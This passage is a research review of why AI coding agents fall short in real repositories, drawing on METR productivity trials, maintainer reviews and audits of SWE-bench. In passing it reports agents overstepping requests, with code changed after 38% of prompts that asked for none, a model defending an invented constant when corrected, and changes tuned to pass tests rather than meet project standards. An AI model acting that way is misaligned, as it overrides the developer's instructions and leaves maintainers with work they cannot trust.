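These arguments and the training-data account suggest five reasons an agent that knows the tools might still fail at a project. For each reason, the table shows what should happen if it is correct and someone adds documents, uses a stronger model, has a reviewer comment on the work, or lets the agent ask questions.

| Reason for failure | More documents | Stronger model | Reviewer's feedback | Permission to ask |
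|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has written the knowledge down | Help only if an insider writes new ones | Helps a little, through better guesses | Helps | Helps, if someone knows the answer |
| The agent doesn't find what people have written | Help little, unless someone puts the right passage in the prompt | Helps | Helps, especially if it says where to look | Helps somewhat |
| The agent doesn't notice that anything is missing | Help if they reach the agent without a search | Uncertain | Helps a lot | Hardly helps |
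| The agent keeps nothing from one job to the next | Help if they record earlier lessons | Speeds up relearning | Helps on the current job only | Helps, but the same questions return |
| Nobody trained or asked the agent to meet the project's standards | Hardly help, unless they give instructions | Hardly helps, if training rewards the same things | Helps a lot | Helps only if it asks about standards |

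*Nobody has written the knowledge down.* An agent could not have found scikit-learn's decision to deprecate `copy` before someone recorded it. If this is the usual problem, agents should still fail when given every existing document, but succeed once an insider adds a short note. A better model could infer more from the code, but it would still be guessing. If the knowledge is tacit in Polanyi's strict sense, the note would help only partly, and examples or repeated correction should work better.

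*The agent doesn't find what people have written.* Group B's mistakes may have been of this kind. An agent's mistakes would also be of this kind if it never opened the page with scikit-learn's two-release rule. Adding more pages could make matters worse by giving the agent more to search. The clearest test is to paste a passage that is already in the repository into the prompt. This adds no new knowledge to the project, so any improvement must come from saving the agent the search or drawing its attention to the passage. A stronger model should help here because it can search more cleverly and for longer.

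*The agent doesn't notice that anything is missing.* An agent that reads "Copy param ignored" and makes `copy` work has an answer that looks complete, so it has no reason to look for a deprecation policy or ask whether the maintainers still want the setting. Ryle described the same problem in his chess pupil, who wouldn't think of the right maxim when he needed it. Mismatched saliences make it worse, since the insider doesn't think to mention a policy that the agent doesn't think to ask about.

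Allowing an agent to ask questions helps little if it doesn't detect that it is missing information. Requiring it to list its assumptions, or having a maintainer volunteer the facts, should help much more. A stronger model might be better at detecting when it lacks information, or it might fill the gap with a more convincing guess.

*The agent keeps nothing from one job to the next.* Goedecke considers this a central weakness, because agents must rebuild their theory of a codebase every time they start. If a reviewer explains on Monday which warning category the project uses, the agent may make the same mistake on Tuesday. To test this, one could give an agent and a newly hired programmer the same ten jobs in one repository, in the same order. The programmer should get faster and need fewer corrections, while the agent's tenth job should go much like its first. Saved notes should narrow the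 difference, though in Naur's view they could never replace the understanding a person gains from doing the work.

*Nobody trained or asked the agent to meet the project's standards.* Naur observed that programmers can usually make a given change in many ways that all produce the correct behavior. Some fit the program's design, and others are patches stuck onto it. Both can pass the same tests if the program behaves the same, so training that rewards passing tests does little to favor the better design, even though the model might be able to produce it. An instruction such as "match the style of the surrounding files and keep the change small" contains no facts about the project, so if it substantially improves the work, the agent already had the ability. In that case, feedback should also work quickly. A stronger model with the same training goal might only get better at passing tests.

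### When several hold at once

All five can be true of the same agent, or even of the same job. This complicates experiments, because removing one obstacle may only expose the next. Suppose a job depends on an unwritten rule. Somebody adds the rule to the documentation, and the agent then finds it in half of its runs and applies it correctly in 60% of those, so the success rate rises from zero to 30%. An experimenter who saw 70% of runs still failing might conclude that documentation hardly mattered, although no run could have succeeded without it.

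The same remedy can also work for different reasons. A reviewer who writes "use the existing helper function" may be supplying an unwritten fact, pointing to a file the agent missed, or reminding it of a standard it could have met unprompted. Feedback therefore helps in every row of the table, so it is poor evidence for any one explanation. Pasting in an existing passage, or giving an instruction that contains no facts, is more informative.

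On METR's issue 11, a contractor who was as new to the repository as the models succeeded where they all failed. Lack of memory between jobs therefore can't fully explain the models' failures. Neither can unwritten knowledge, unless someone at METR gave the contractor information that the models didn't get. The models may have missed written conventions, failed to recognize that they needed any, or stopped short of the required standard. One contractor and one issue aren't enough to tell which.

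As models get better at searching and more persistent, agents should overlook fewer rules, but these improvements won't recover decisions that nobody recorded or change what training rewards. If the explanations are right, today's agents should spend less time finding their way around a repository than agents did in 2024, and a larger share of their remaining failures should come from unrecorded decisions and standards that no test checks.

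## Studies of developers using AI in projects they know well

In METR's small test, agents and developers who knew the project worked separately. In ordinary work, such a developer often works with the agent and can supply a missing fact or reject a change that doesn't fit. If agents lack project context, they should save these developers less time than their technical knowledge would suggest, and the developers should be able to describe what the agents were missing.

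### The 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial that timed the work of 16 regular contributors to large open-source repositories. On average, the developers had worked on their repository for five years and made 1,500 commits (recorded sets of changes). The repositories were about ten years old and averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

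Each developer listed real tasks from the project, split up any likely to take more than two hours, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. Because developers defined the tasks before the toss, they couldn't make AI look better by splitting the same work into more tasks. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They usually recorded their screens, submitted the finished work to the project's normal review, and reported the total time, including any corrections the reviewer wanted.

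Becker and colleagues expressed the effect of AI as a percentage change in time:

S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1

A negative S means that AI saved time. Over 246 jobs, 136 with AI and 110 without, S was +19%, so the work took longer when developers could use AI. The raw averages give 34%, but judging by the developers' forecasts, the jobs assigned to AI happened to be slightly harder, and the 19% corrects for this. A later update, METR (2026), gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39%, so a slowdown is fairly likely but its size is very uncertain.

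Neither the developers nor the experts surveyed had expected this result. The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning, who knew the trial's design, predicted savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

### Where missing context comes in

A developer who noticed that AI was slowing the work down could simply have stopped using it. So the slowdown needs at least two ingredients, something that costs time and a failure to notice the cost. Becker and colleagues drew up 20 possible causes, including flaws in their own experiment, and checked each against the recordings, surveys, interviews and subsets of the data. They judged six of them unlikely, among them the use of outdated models, and found unclear evidence for nine, such as time spent waiting for the AI. These are the five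 they considered likely:

| Likely cause of the slowdown | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Developers overestimated how much AI helped | Their forecasts, and their estimates afterwards |
| Developers knew their repositories very well | A larger slowdown on familiar kinds of job, and developers' remarks |
| The repositories were large and complex | Developers' remarks, and the size and age of the repositories |
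| AI output was unreliable | Developers accepted fewer than 44% of suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up AI output |
| AI lacked "implicit repository context" | Developers' remarks |

Becker and colleagues use the term "implicit repository context" for developers' unwritten knowledge of a codebase. One developer said that AI behaved like a new contributor and "doesn't pick the right location to make the edits." Another knew what data would pass through a piece of code, and so knew that a particular line had to stay because of a "weird case of backwards compatibility". The model lacked this information about the data, which the developer found very hard to explain to it.

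These examples closely resemble the case of METR's maintainer and her memory of earlier bugs. But the only evidence for this cause is developers' remarks. Becker and colleagues grouped recurring complaints from the developers' notes and often asked probing questions to follow up their own hunches, which they admit may have biased the answers. They write that developers "often" mentioned the problem, but give no count. They also didn't compare tasks that needed a lot of undocumented knowledge with tasks that needed little.

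In the later part of the trial, developers rated their experience with each type of job from 1 to 5, and AI slowed them down more on the jobs they rated 4 or 5. These ratings mix general skill with familiarity with the project, because a developer can be an expert at a type of job, such as writing tests, in any repository. A rating of how much reference material the job required seems to show the same pattern, but that result is hard to use because the paper's cut-off for "low" needs contradicts its description of the scale.

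The trial randomized only whether developers could use AI, so it also can't show how much of the 19% slowdown came from missing context. Every developer knew the repository well, and nearly every repository was big and old. The likely causes also overlap. If a developer rejected a suggestion because it ignored a project convention, the time was lost to both unreliable output and missing context, and can't be divided between them.

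If a job takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, the 9% of time spent checking and cleaning up the AI's output comes to about 11 minutes. Even if missing context caused all of that work, which is unlikely, eliminating that work would only cut the job to 108 minutes, still longer than without AI. Missing context might also add time through rewritten prompts and abandoned attempts, but the labels on the recordings cover only what developers did, not why. To measure the effect of missing context, a trial would need to have a colleague write down the relevant background for a randomly chosen half of the jobs that allow AI.

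Some of the insiders' remarks match METR's original contrast. A developer who had never used Git hooks, scripts that run automatically at set points such as when a programmer records a change, estimated that the job would have taken three hours longer without AI. The model filled a gap in this insider's knowledge like the one METR's contractors had with DVC. Another developer asked Cursor how the project tested deprecations and learned of a helper function "that I didn't even know existed". Developers with five years on a million-line repository can evidently still have gaps in their knowledge of it, which an agent can sometimes fill if the answer is in the files.

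### One maintainer's nine jobs with AI

One of the 16 participants is the only active maintainer of jsdom, which reproduces much of a web browser in about a million lines of JavaScript. He did nine tasks with AI and ten without, and wrote a report on each.

He was most surprised by how badly the agent fitted in with the existing code. He had it write large numbers of tests in a repository where the neighbouring folders were full of examples. It still left out the customary link to the issue, repeated the test's name where the project doesn't, and made up new situations to test instead of reproducing the bug that the user had reported. Anyone could have inferred these conventions from the neighbouring files, so they weren't strictly unwritten knowledge. Once he had refined his prompt, the agent sometimes produced three or four tests in a row that needed no changes, until the session went wrong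 and he had to start again. So the agent could do the work, but had either missed the conventions or not treated them as binding.

His other complaint was about web standards, which are public and included in models' training data. In CSS, the language for styling web pages, each older type of rule has a numbered constant in the browser's programming interface, but newer types don't. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro kept adding a constant with an invented number for one of the newer types, and argued for it when he objected. The error came from the model's general technical knowledge, in what looks like the overshadowing that Collins and Thorne describe, where a model follows a well-established pattern instead of the case at hand.

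He had little experience with agents before the trial, and didn't think nine tasks justified setting up standing instructions for jsdom. He doubts that inexperience explains much of the slowdown. The trial's data give this view some support, since developers who had used Cursor before slowed down by about as much as those who hadn't.

### METR's second attempt

The 2025 result is based on tools that are now old. Becker and colleagues expected better tools to change the result, partly because agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could already get the core of some of these tasks right on their own. In August 2025, METR started a new study with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 repositories.

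This time the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, and the new ones 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, running from 38% less to 9% more for the returning group and from 15% less to 9% more for the new one. METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part for that reason, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back jobs they didn't want to risk having to do by hand. One said they avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

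A study can underestimate how much time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten jobs that each take two hours by hand. AI makes no difference to seven of them and cuts the other three to half an hour each. Over all ten, AI reduces the total from 20 hours to 15.5, a saving of 22.5%. If the developer leaves those three jobs out of the study, the measured saving is zero.

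METR had also lowered the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off some developers. Some participants ran several agents at once or did something else while an agent worked, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR concludes that developers probably did gain more from AI by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) makes a slightly stronger claim, describing "material acceleration" from newer models.

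Even an unbiased estimate would not settle the role of context. Between the two studies, the models improved, many developers moved from an agent inside an editor to more independent ones such as Claude Code and Codex, and the mix of tasks changed. Any of these changes could have turned a loss into a gain even if agents had no more access to unwritten decisions than before. Results from the new developers suggest, but only very weakly, that missing context was not the main limit on AI's benefit. METR recruited them from a wider range of projects, including smaller and younger ones, which should have less history to know. If missing context were the main limit, these developers should have gained more than the returning ones, but their estimated gain was smaller. The evidence is weak because the intervals for the two estimates overlap almost completely and the two groups may have withheld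 different kinds of tasks from the study.

METR has since tried methods that don't require anyone to give up AI. Its exploratory analysis of coding sessions from January 2026 (METR, 2026) estimated that seven of its technical staff did their Claude Code tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast as they would have without it. The analysis presents this as a soft upper bound, since doing some tasks ten times as fast doesn't mean creating ten times as much value.

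From February to April, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers. It separated speed from value because a researcher may use AI to build a dashboard in an hour that would have taken a week, even though nobody would have spent a week on it. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR leans towards the explanation that they know the earlier trial too well to trust their impressions, but AI may also help less with the kind of work they do. The survey results don't show which explanation is right.

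### Why counting output doesn't answer the question

Larger studies measure how much developers produce. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told them to double their output with AI. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that rise would have happened anyway, so the study also compared developers with coworkers in the same month whose use of AI hadn't changed. Its preferred estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's pull requests by 1.46. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

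The study by He and colleagues also compared newer and older repositories. After developers took up AI, their pull requests rose by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% could be due to chance. This would fit the idea that missing history holds agents back, since old code has more forgotten decisions behind it, as Naur's compiler did after ten years. But the company's old code centres on a Ruby program begun in 2012, while the newer services use TypeScript, Python and Go, so the study can't separate the effect of the code's age from that of its technology. New repositories may also have more features left to build.

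In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, comparing each one who adopted AI tools with a similar developer from a year earlier. With the full range of tools, commits rose by 180%, the number of projects a developer worked on rose by 50%, and releases (packaged versions that users can install) rose by only 30%.

They explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. The two are poor substitutes, with an estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.25. For a single stage, one can write

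Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the incoming code, H is human effort and Y is the result. The exponent −3 follows from the elasticity, and the equal weights are an assumption to keep the example simple. With X and H both at 1, Y is 1. If X grows without limit while H stays the same, Y only reaches the cube root of 2, about 1.26. An endless supply of code then yields 26% more finished work.

This human effort includes reviewing pull requests, which requires project context. Reviewing also requires time and the authority to approve a change, so even a reviewer who knew everything about the project could have a backlog. Demirer and colleagues didn't try to separate the effects of context, time and authority.

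More fundamentally, such counts are a poor measure of what agents know because the agent and the developer produce a pull request together. If a developer who knows the project supplies every missing fact and corrects every misplaced edit, the count goes up without showing what the agent didn't know. A merge also doesn't guarantee that anyone checked whether the change fit the codebase. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share where a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

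### Watching developers supply what is missing

To see what developers who know a project contribute when working with an AI agent, Kumar and colleagues observed 19 Microsoft developers in early 2025. The developers used Cursor's agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to work on open issues in public repositories to which they had already contributed. They thought aloud during sessions of about an hour, and the researchers recorded the sessions and classified each of the 269 prompts. Most participants were new to Cursor, and all were told to use the agent as much as possible, so the study shows more about how people cope with an agent than about how they would choose to use one.

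The researchers marked a prompt as containing expert knowledge if the developer told the agent something about the implementation or conventions that it couldn't have learned from the issue or from sources such as test logs. For example, one developer gave the agent project context by telling it, "Usually we don't set an upperbound," and adding that version 3.10 should be fine now.

Developers gave such information in 49% of the prompts that asked for a new change and in 65% of those that asked the agent to improve an earlier one. So they gave much of it only after the agent had got something wrong. That fits Collins's idea of mismatched saliences, with the agent's mistake exposing the gap. Kumar and colleagues point out that it also fits ordinary management, since good managers leave the details to the engineer and correct afterwards. People with more than ten recent commits in the repository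 supplied expert knowledge in 70% of their prompts for code changes, compared with 48% for people with fewer commits.

The developers abandoned four of the 33 issues for outside reasons, such as new doubts that the issue was valid. Of the other 29, they solved 16 to their satisfaction. They succeeded on 14 of the 22 issues where they had given the agent expert knowledge (64%), and on two of the seven where they hadn't (29%).

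This comparison is the closest the study comes to measuring the effect of supplying project context, but it is only a rough measure. If expert knowledge made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about 12% of the time. The developers also decided for themselves whether to share what they knew. Successful attempts averaged 10.3 prompts, against 7.1 for unsuccessful ones, and a longer conversation gives a developer more chances to mention something. Developers who wrote some of the code themselves also did better (they succeeded on 11 of 14 issues, against 5 of 15 for the others), so those who shared their knowledge may have been more involved in general.

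Kumar and colleagues say that the agent was sometimes a poor collaborator because it lacked tacit knowledge. In one example, a developer saw that a set of tests was taking unusually long and knew from experience with the repository that they must be failing, but the agent kept waiting. This is close to tacit knowledge in the strict sense, because the developer had learned from experience how long was too long, although they could have told the agent that the tests were failing and chose not to. In the other example, the agent explained part of the codebase in a way that seemed to contradict a maintainer's written comments on the issue. The agent had either not received those comments or not taken them into account, so tacit knowledge isn't needed to explain the problem.

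### Knowledge passed on by word of mouth

The agents in that study ran on a 2024 model. More recently, Lyu and colleagues interviewed 20 people who build agents, most of whom use them every day. The interviewees came from 12 organisations, and 15 of the 20 worked at large technology companies. Each interview lasted 60 to 75 minutes. The researchers then surveyed 80 other builders about their conclusions.

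By this time, developers were no longer complaining that agents waste time. Sixteen of the 20 interviewees said that agents had made their programming faster, and none reported a slowdown. But they still described a problem that more speed doesn't solve. Some project knowledge is "passed down by word of mouth", as one interviewee put it, and no search system will find it. Another kept the agent's context as small as possible, saying that too much material confuses it.

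Several of the builders' remarks are about more than unrecorded facts. One builder suggested that taste sets an outstanding senior developer apart from a strong graduate, because such people "know where to make a change" and what a good one would look like, but asked how anyone could define that, let alone measure it. A year earlier, a participant in METR's trial had complained about older models that AI doesn't pick the right place to edit. Choosing the right place may require knowing an unwritten fact or using judgement in Ryle's sense, and an insider who sees an edit in the wrong place can't always tell which was missing.

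### Agents that stop and ask

A new employee who needs knowledge that is passed on by word of mouth asks a colleague. Two of the 20 people Lyu and colleagues interviewed described a similar practice for agents. When the agent finds partway through a task that it lacks information, it pauses instead of guessing. A developer then finds someone who knows the answer and turns it into instructions the agent can use. Others write recurring pitfalls and conventions into context files and similar guides so that the same questions don't come up again.

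In the survey, pausing received an effectiveness rating of 83.5%, and writing knowledge into reusable guides received 83.8%. Both figures are opinions, and a builder could rate pausing highly without having tried it. Lyu and colleagues didn't compare agents that pause with agents that guess.

Kumar and colleagues give some reason to doubt that agents of early 2025 would have asked the right questions. Their agent ended 62% of its responses by suggesting what to do next, but developers took up only 7% of these suggestions. Most were vague, and they tended to propose moving on to another step when the developer still wanted the last one fixed. The few that developers took up were more specific. The agent also often did things that nobody had requested, and it changed code after 38% of the prompts that hadn't asked for code changes. One participant wrote that it "never stopped thinking it knew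 how to solve the problem". An agent in that state doesn't ask questions even when it is allowed to, as one would expect if it fails to notice that it lacks information. Newer models may well be better at this, but neither study tested it.

Asking questions also takes the maintainer's time. On the five-minute jobs in METR's own repository, review already offsets much of the time saved, and a single two-minute question to the maintainer would offset the rest. Two minutes would hardly matter on work that takes a person a week, so asking should become more worthwhile as agents take on longer jobs. A fair test would give the same agent the same jobs with and without access to a maintainer, and count both the successes and the maintainer's minutes.

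### What developers can and can't report

Much of the evidence for missing project context comes from developers' own accounts, and METR's trial shows where such accounts are unreliable. Developers in the trial misjudged the effect of AI by about 40 percentage points, but they predicted fairly well which jobs would take longer. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for jobs with AI and 0.59 for jobs without. They couldn't judge how long a job done with AI would have taken without it, or the reverse.

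Estimating how much missing context slows an agent down requires a person to imagine the same agent doing the same job fully informed. Later survey answers show no sign that people have become better at such comparisons. In METR's 2026 survey, the median respondent estimated that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025, when the trial that measured a slowdown was under way. The survey and the trial could both be right, because they involved mostly different people and value isn't the same as speed. But METR also looked closely at seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could examine the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

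Developers' reports are more reliable when they describe a particular event, such as an agent deleting a line needed for old data, because anyone with the pull request can check them. Enough of these reports can show that agents fail because they lack project knowledge, but not how often. Nobody counts the times an agent needed an unwritten fact and guessed it correctly, and the people who talk to researchers are seldom typical. About 2% of the people METR emailed for its survey responded. Lyu and colleagues' interviewees build agents for a living, and may be inclined to blame a failure on the customer's undocumented project before they blame the agent.

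Developers can be more certain that a change doesn't fit their project than why it doesn't. "It lacked context" is a natural explanation for any such change, including the jsdom tests, where the conventions were visible in the next folder. Developers can also overlook knowledge that they use without thinking. The developer who sensed that the tests were failing never told the agent. Kumar and colleagues know this because they were watching, and a questionnaire would probably have missed it.

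## What maintainers say of code that passes the tests

A developer who has spent an hour steering an agent may struggle to explain why its change doesn't fit. A reviewer who judges only the finished change can compare it with the rest of the project, decide whether to merge it, and list its faults. METR has twice collected such reviews of changes that agents made on their own and compared them with automated test results.

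### Fifteen changes, none ready to merge

In August 2025, METR published a study of 18 issues from two of the repositories in its trial with experienced developers. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library of about 8 million lines, and three from hypothesis, a Python tool that generates test data. Maintainers had needed between 20 minutes and four hours per issue, averaging 1.3 hours. METR graded the agent with tests written by the people who had fixed the issues, and did not show the agent those tests.

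The agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a basic scaffold, passed all the tests in 38% of its runs, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR's staff then reviewed one random run for each of 15 issues to judge whether a maintainer could merge the change without substantial extra work. They rejected all 15 changes, including the four that had passed every test. The table lists the problems they found.

| Fault | Changes that failed the tests (11) | Changes that passed the tests (4) |
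|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below the project's standard | 89% (of the nine that needed any) | 75% |
| Formatting, linting or typing faults | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality faults, such as verbose or brittle code | 64% | 50% |

Linting is an automatic check for style errors and likely mistakes. Every change had at least three of the five faults, and three changes had all of them. Apart from the core function, changes that passed the tests had much the same faults as those that failed, but only four changes passed, so each one accounts for 25 percentage points.

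METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a change mergeable, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests, which is about a third of the time a maintainer took on an average issue. These estimates are rough and probably low, because the staff could see the human solution, which a developer would not have. The verdicts are also uncertain, because fifteen rejections in a row are compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to about 20%, and METR's staff knew that an agent had written the code and didn't maintain either project.

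### One function, written twice

One stdlib-js issue was a request for a function that extracts part of a string without splitting any characters. JavaScript counts text in small storage units, and one visible character can take up several. An emoji of a family of four takes up 11, so a cut in the wrong place leaves only part of the family. The new function, `sliceGraphemeClusters`, had to count in *grapheme clusters*, which are characters as a reader sees them. The issue gave the function's name and its three arguments (a string, a start and an end) and linked to a related function in the same folder.

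The agent's version passed all 26 tests. METR prints it next to the human one:

| Step | Human version | Agent's version |
|---|---|---|
| Check the arguments | No check | Raises an error unless the first is a string and the others are whole numbers |
| Count the characters | Calls the project's existing `numGraphemeClusters` | Adds a new function, `findAllBreaks`, which lists every boundary between characters |
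| Handle negative positions | Counts back from the end | The same |
| Produce the result | Goes through the string and collects the characters in range | Makes a single cut at the listed boundaries |

The two versions give the same results for valid arguments. The agent's version also checks whether a count is zero just after setting it to the number of boundaries plus one, so the check can never take effect.

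METR criticizes the agent's code for being verbose, not using `numGraphemeClusters`, and including redundant type checks. It also finds problems with the tests, documentation and formatting, and estimates that the repairs would take 15 minutes. It doesn't say whether any of these faults broke a stdlib-js convention.

Verbose code is a fault in any project. Programmers generally prefer to reuse existing code too, but the agent first had to find out that this project already had a function for counting grapheme clusters. The type checks are the most likely breach of a project convention. Many projects welcome a function that checks its arguments, so whether a check is redundant depends on which part of the program is responsible for checking. The new function belongs in a folder named `base`. METR also prints the human code for `forEach`, another `base` function, and that has no type checks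 either. Presumably, `base` functions leave checking to the code that calls them. This rule wasn't in the issue, and the line in the issue that all arguments "should be required" may even have led the agent to add the checks.

`forEach` applies a given function to each element of an array. The agent's version passed the tests but returned the array, while the human version returns nothing. Unlike the human version, it also skipped gaps in the array. METR's reviewer couldn't tell from the issue which behaviour was right. The formatting is easier to judge, because the human code has a space inside every bracket. The agent followed that style except in a few lines in the middle of its code.

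### A blind review by maintainers

For a second study, in March 2026, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 changes that five models had made for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The oldest model was the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The human solutions to these tasks changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the 2025 study.

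METR didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written each change, although some may have guessed. It deleted leftover debugging files and asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, both of which helped the agents. But the maintainers couldn't run a project's usual automatic checks, because METR had restored each repository to an old state.

METR also mixed in 47 human changes that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore treats 68% as a perfect score and adjusts the agents' results to match:

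adjusted rate = raw acceptance rate / 0.68

If maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted rate is 50%.

This calculation assumes that maintainers turn down 32% of good changes and never accept a bad one. Suppose instead that they accept one bad change in ten. If *g* is the share of good changes, a raw rate of 34% means that

0.68*g* + 0.10(1 − *g*) = 0.34

which gives *g* = 41%, so the adjustment would flatter the agents. The 68% is itself uncertain. With only 47 changes, the true figure could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted rate in the example between 43% and 63%. METR's margins of error leave this out.

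On average, the maintainers rated human changes about 90% of the way to mergeable, so many of their objections must have been minor. Standards also change, as scikit-learn's rule on deprecation warnings did.

Acceptance rates were 35 percentage points below test pass rates, or 24 points below after the adjustment. These gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of tasks, and that maintainers accepted its changes on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass.

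The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the differences between projects could reflect the reviewer's strictness as much as the project's.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a time horizon of about 50 minutes on these tasks if passing the tests counts as success, and about 8 minutes if a maintainer has to accept the change. METR is confident that tests greatly overstate the horizon, but it is not confident in the exact figures because SWE-bench tasks vary too little in length.

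The evidence that the gap is growing is weaker. Test pass rates rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance rates (standard error 5.5). When METR includes only models that were the best available at release, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). At scikit-learn, acceptance rates rose faster than test pass rates, though the data are noisy.

Maintainers chose a main reason for each rejection: the change didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or its code quality was too low, which included poor style and departures from the project's standards. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the acceptance rate stayed almost the same, but many changes that would once have failed the tests were now rejected only for quality. From Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5, the main improvement was in quality. GPT-5 was substantially worse on quality than Anthropic's models.

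### How much of this is missing project context

METR judged that the 2025 issues required no private knowledge. Both projects hold their discussions in public and document their rules well, and METR's staff read every issue to make sure. The agent still missed project context, but it could have read all of it except a few details, such as what `forEach` should return. Unwritten knowledge therefore explains few of these failures.

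METR had told the agent to search the repository for relevant context and to run any formatting and linting checks it found, but 11 of the 15 changes still had formatting or linting faults. The agent must have missed the checks, failed to get them running, or not acted on the results. Documentation may have been missing simply because METR never asked for it in the instructions. METR did ask the agent to include any scripts it had used for testing, which a maintainer might not want in the repository. METR had spent only a few hours on the instructions, and suggests that project-specific ones with good examples might narrow the gap between passing tests and passing review.

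Missing context seems to have hurt the agent less on the part of the work the tests covered. At the time, METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at about an hour. For issues that take a maintainer 1.3 hours, the simple formula for time horizons predicts a success rate of 43%, close to the actual 38%. If contractors would have needed five times as long, and the agent's success depended on their times, it would predict 13%, outside METR's margin of error. In METR's own repository, however, the models' results were closer to what the contractors' times predicted.

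The choice of issues may partly explain the better result here, since they all came with thorough tests and were probably clearer than most. A maintainer's 1.3 hours also included writing documentation and tests, which the hidden tests didn't check. So on a clear issue in a well-documented project, an agent without an insider's background could often get the code to work, but it did not produce everything else a merge requires.

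The 2026 study can't show how many rejections were due to missing context. A maintainer who chose "code quality" might have meant that the code was clumsy, which any programmer could see, or that it broke a rule known only within the project. To separate the two, METR would have to ask reviewers whether a competent outsider could have made the same objection.

METR also says it is not claiming that agents cannot pass review. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas people usually revise their work after a reviewer comments. METR thinks better prompting could probably fix many of the problems with quality and repository standards.

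The differences between models support that view. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on almost the same number of tasks (61, 60 and 63), but GPT-5 had far more trouble with quality. All three worked from the same issues and repositories, with no access to a maintainer or to unrecorded decisions, so the difference must come from the models themselves. One model may read the surrounding code more carefully than another, or its training may have given more weight to tidy work.

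### Tests that reject correct code

METR assumed that maintainers would have rejected every change that failed the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 such changes, covering 27 issues, and they found acceptable work on only one issue. The result supports this assumption, but with so few issues, the true share of issues with acceptable work could be as high as 19%.

Tests can reject correct work, as the scikit-learn task with its exact warning message shows. OpenAI had earlier screened SWE-bench Verified, but in February 2026 it concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of a model's ability. Many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions, and some of the problems had appeared in models' training data. OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited it as well.

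For *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI used an automatic filter to flag 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. Agents then examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher, who made the final decision, and the agents found 200 of them broken. Five software engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and no longer recommends it.

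Some tests required details that the task description didn't mention, so they failed changes that worked. Some descriptions left out requirements that nobody could reasonably infer, or pointed towards the wrong behaviour. These flaws make agents look worse than they are. Other tests covered too little and accepted incomplete work, which makes agents look better. The engineers named insufficient coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks.

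Models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests would explain some of those passes, and a model that had seen the original solution in training could supply details missing from the task description.

OpenAI's auditing agents could open each repository when deciding whether a task was broken. This let them separate tasks that were really underspecified from those that were merely ambiguous, where nearby code and the project's conventions would settle the question. The rule is sensible for a fair benchmark, but some of the work that maintainers found easy in METR's repository came with very short descriptions, like the single sentence about reweighting, and an auditor might well have thrown such a task out. A benchmark that drops every task with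 unrecoverable details can test whether agents find written context, but it can't measure how often real work depends on unwritten knowledge.

### FrontierCode

FrontierCode is an attempt to turn a maintainer's judgement into a repeatable test. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, released it in June 2026. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 open-source developers wrote 150 tasks from 36 repositories they help to maintain, and spent over 40 hours on each task. For every task, the developer listed criteria and marked some as *blockers*, meaning that the developer would refuse to merge a change that failed one.

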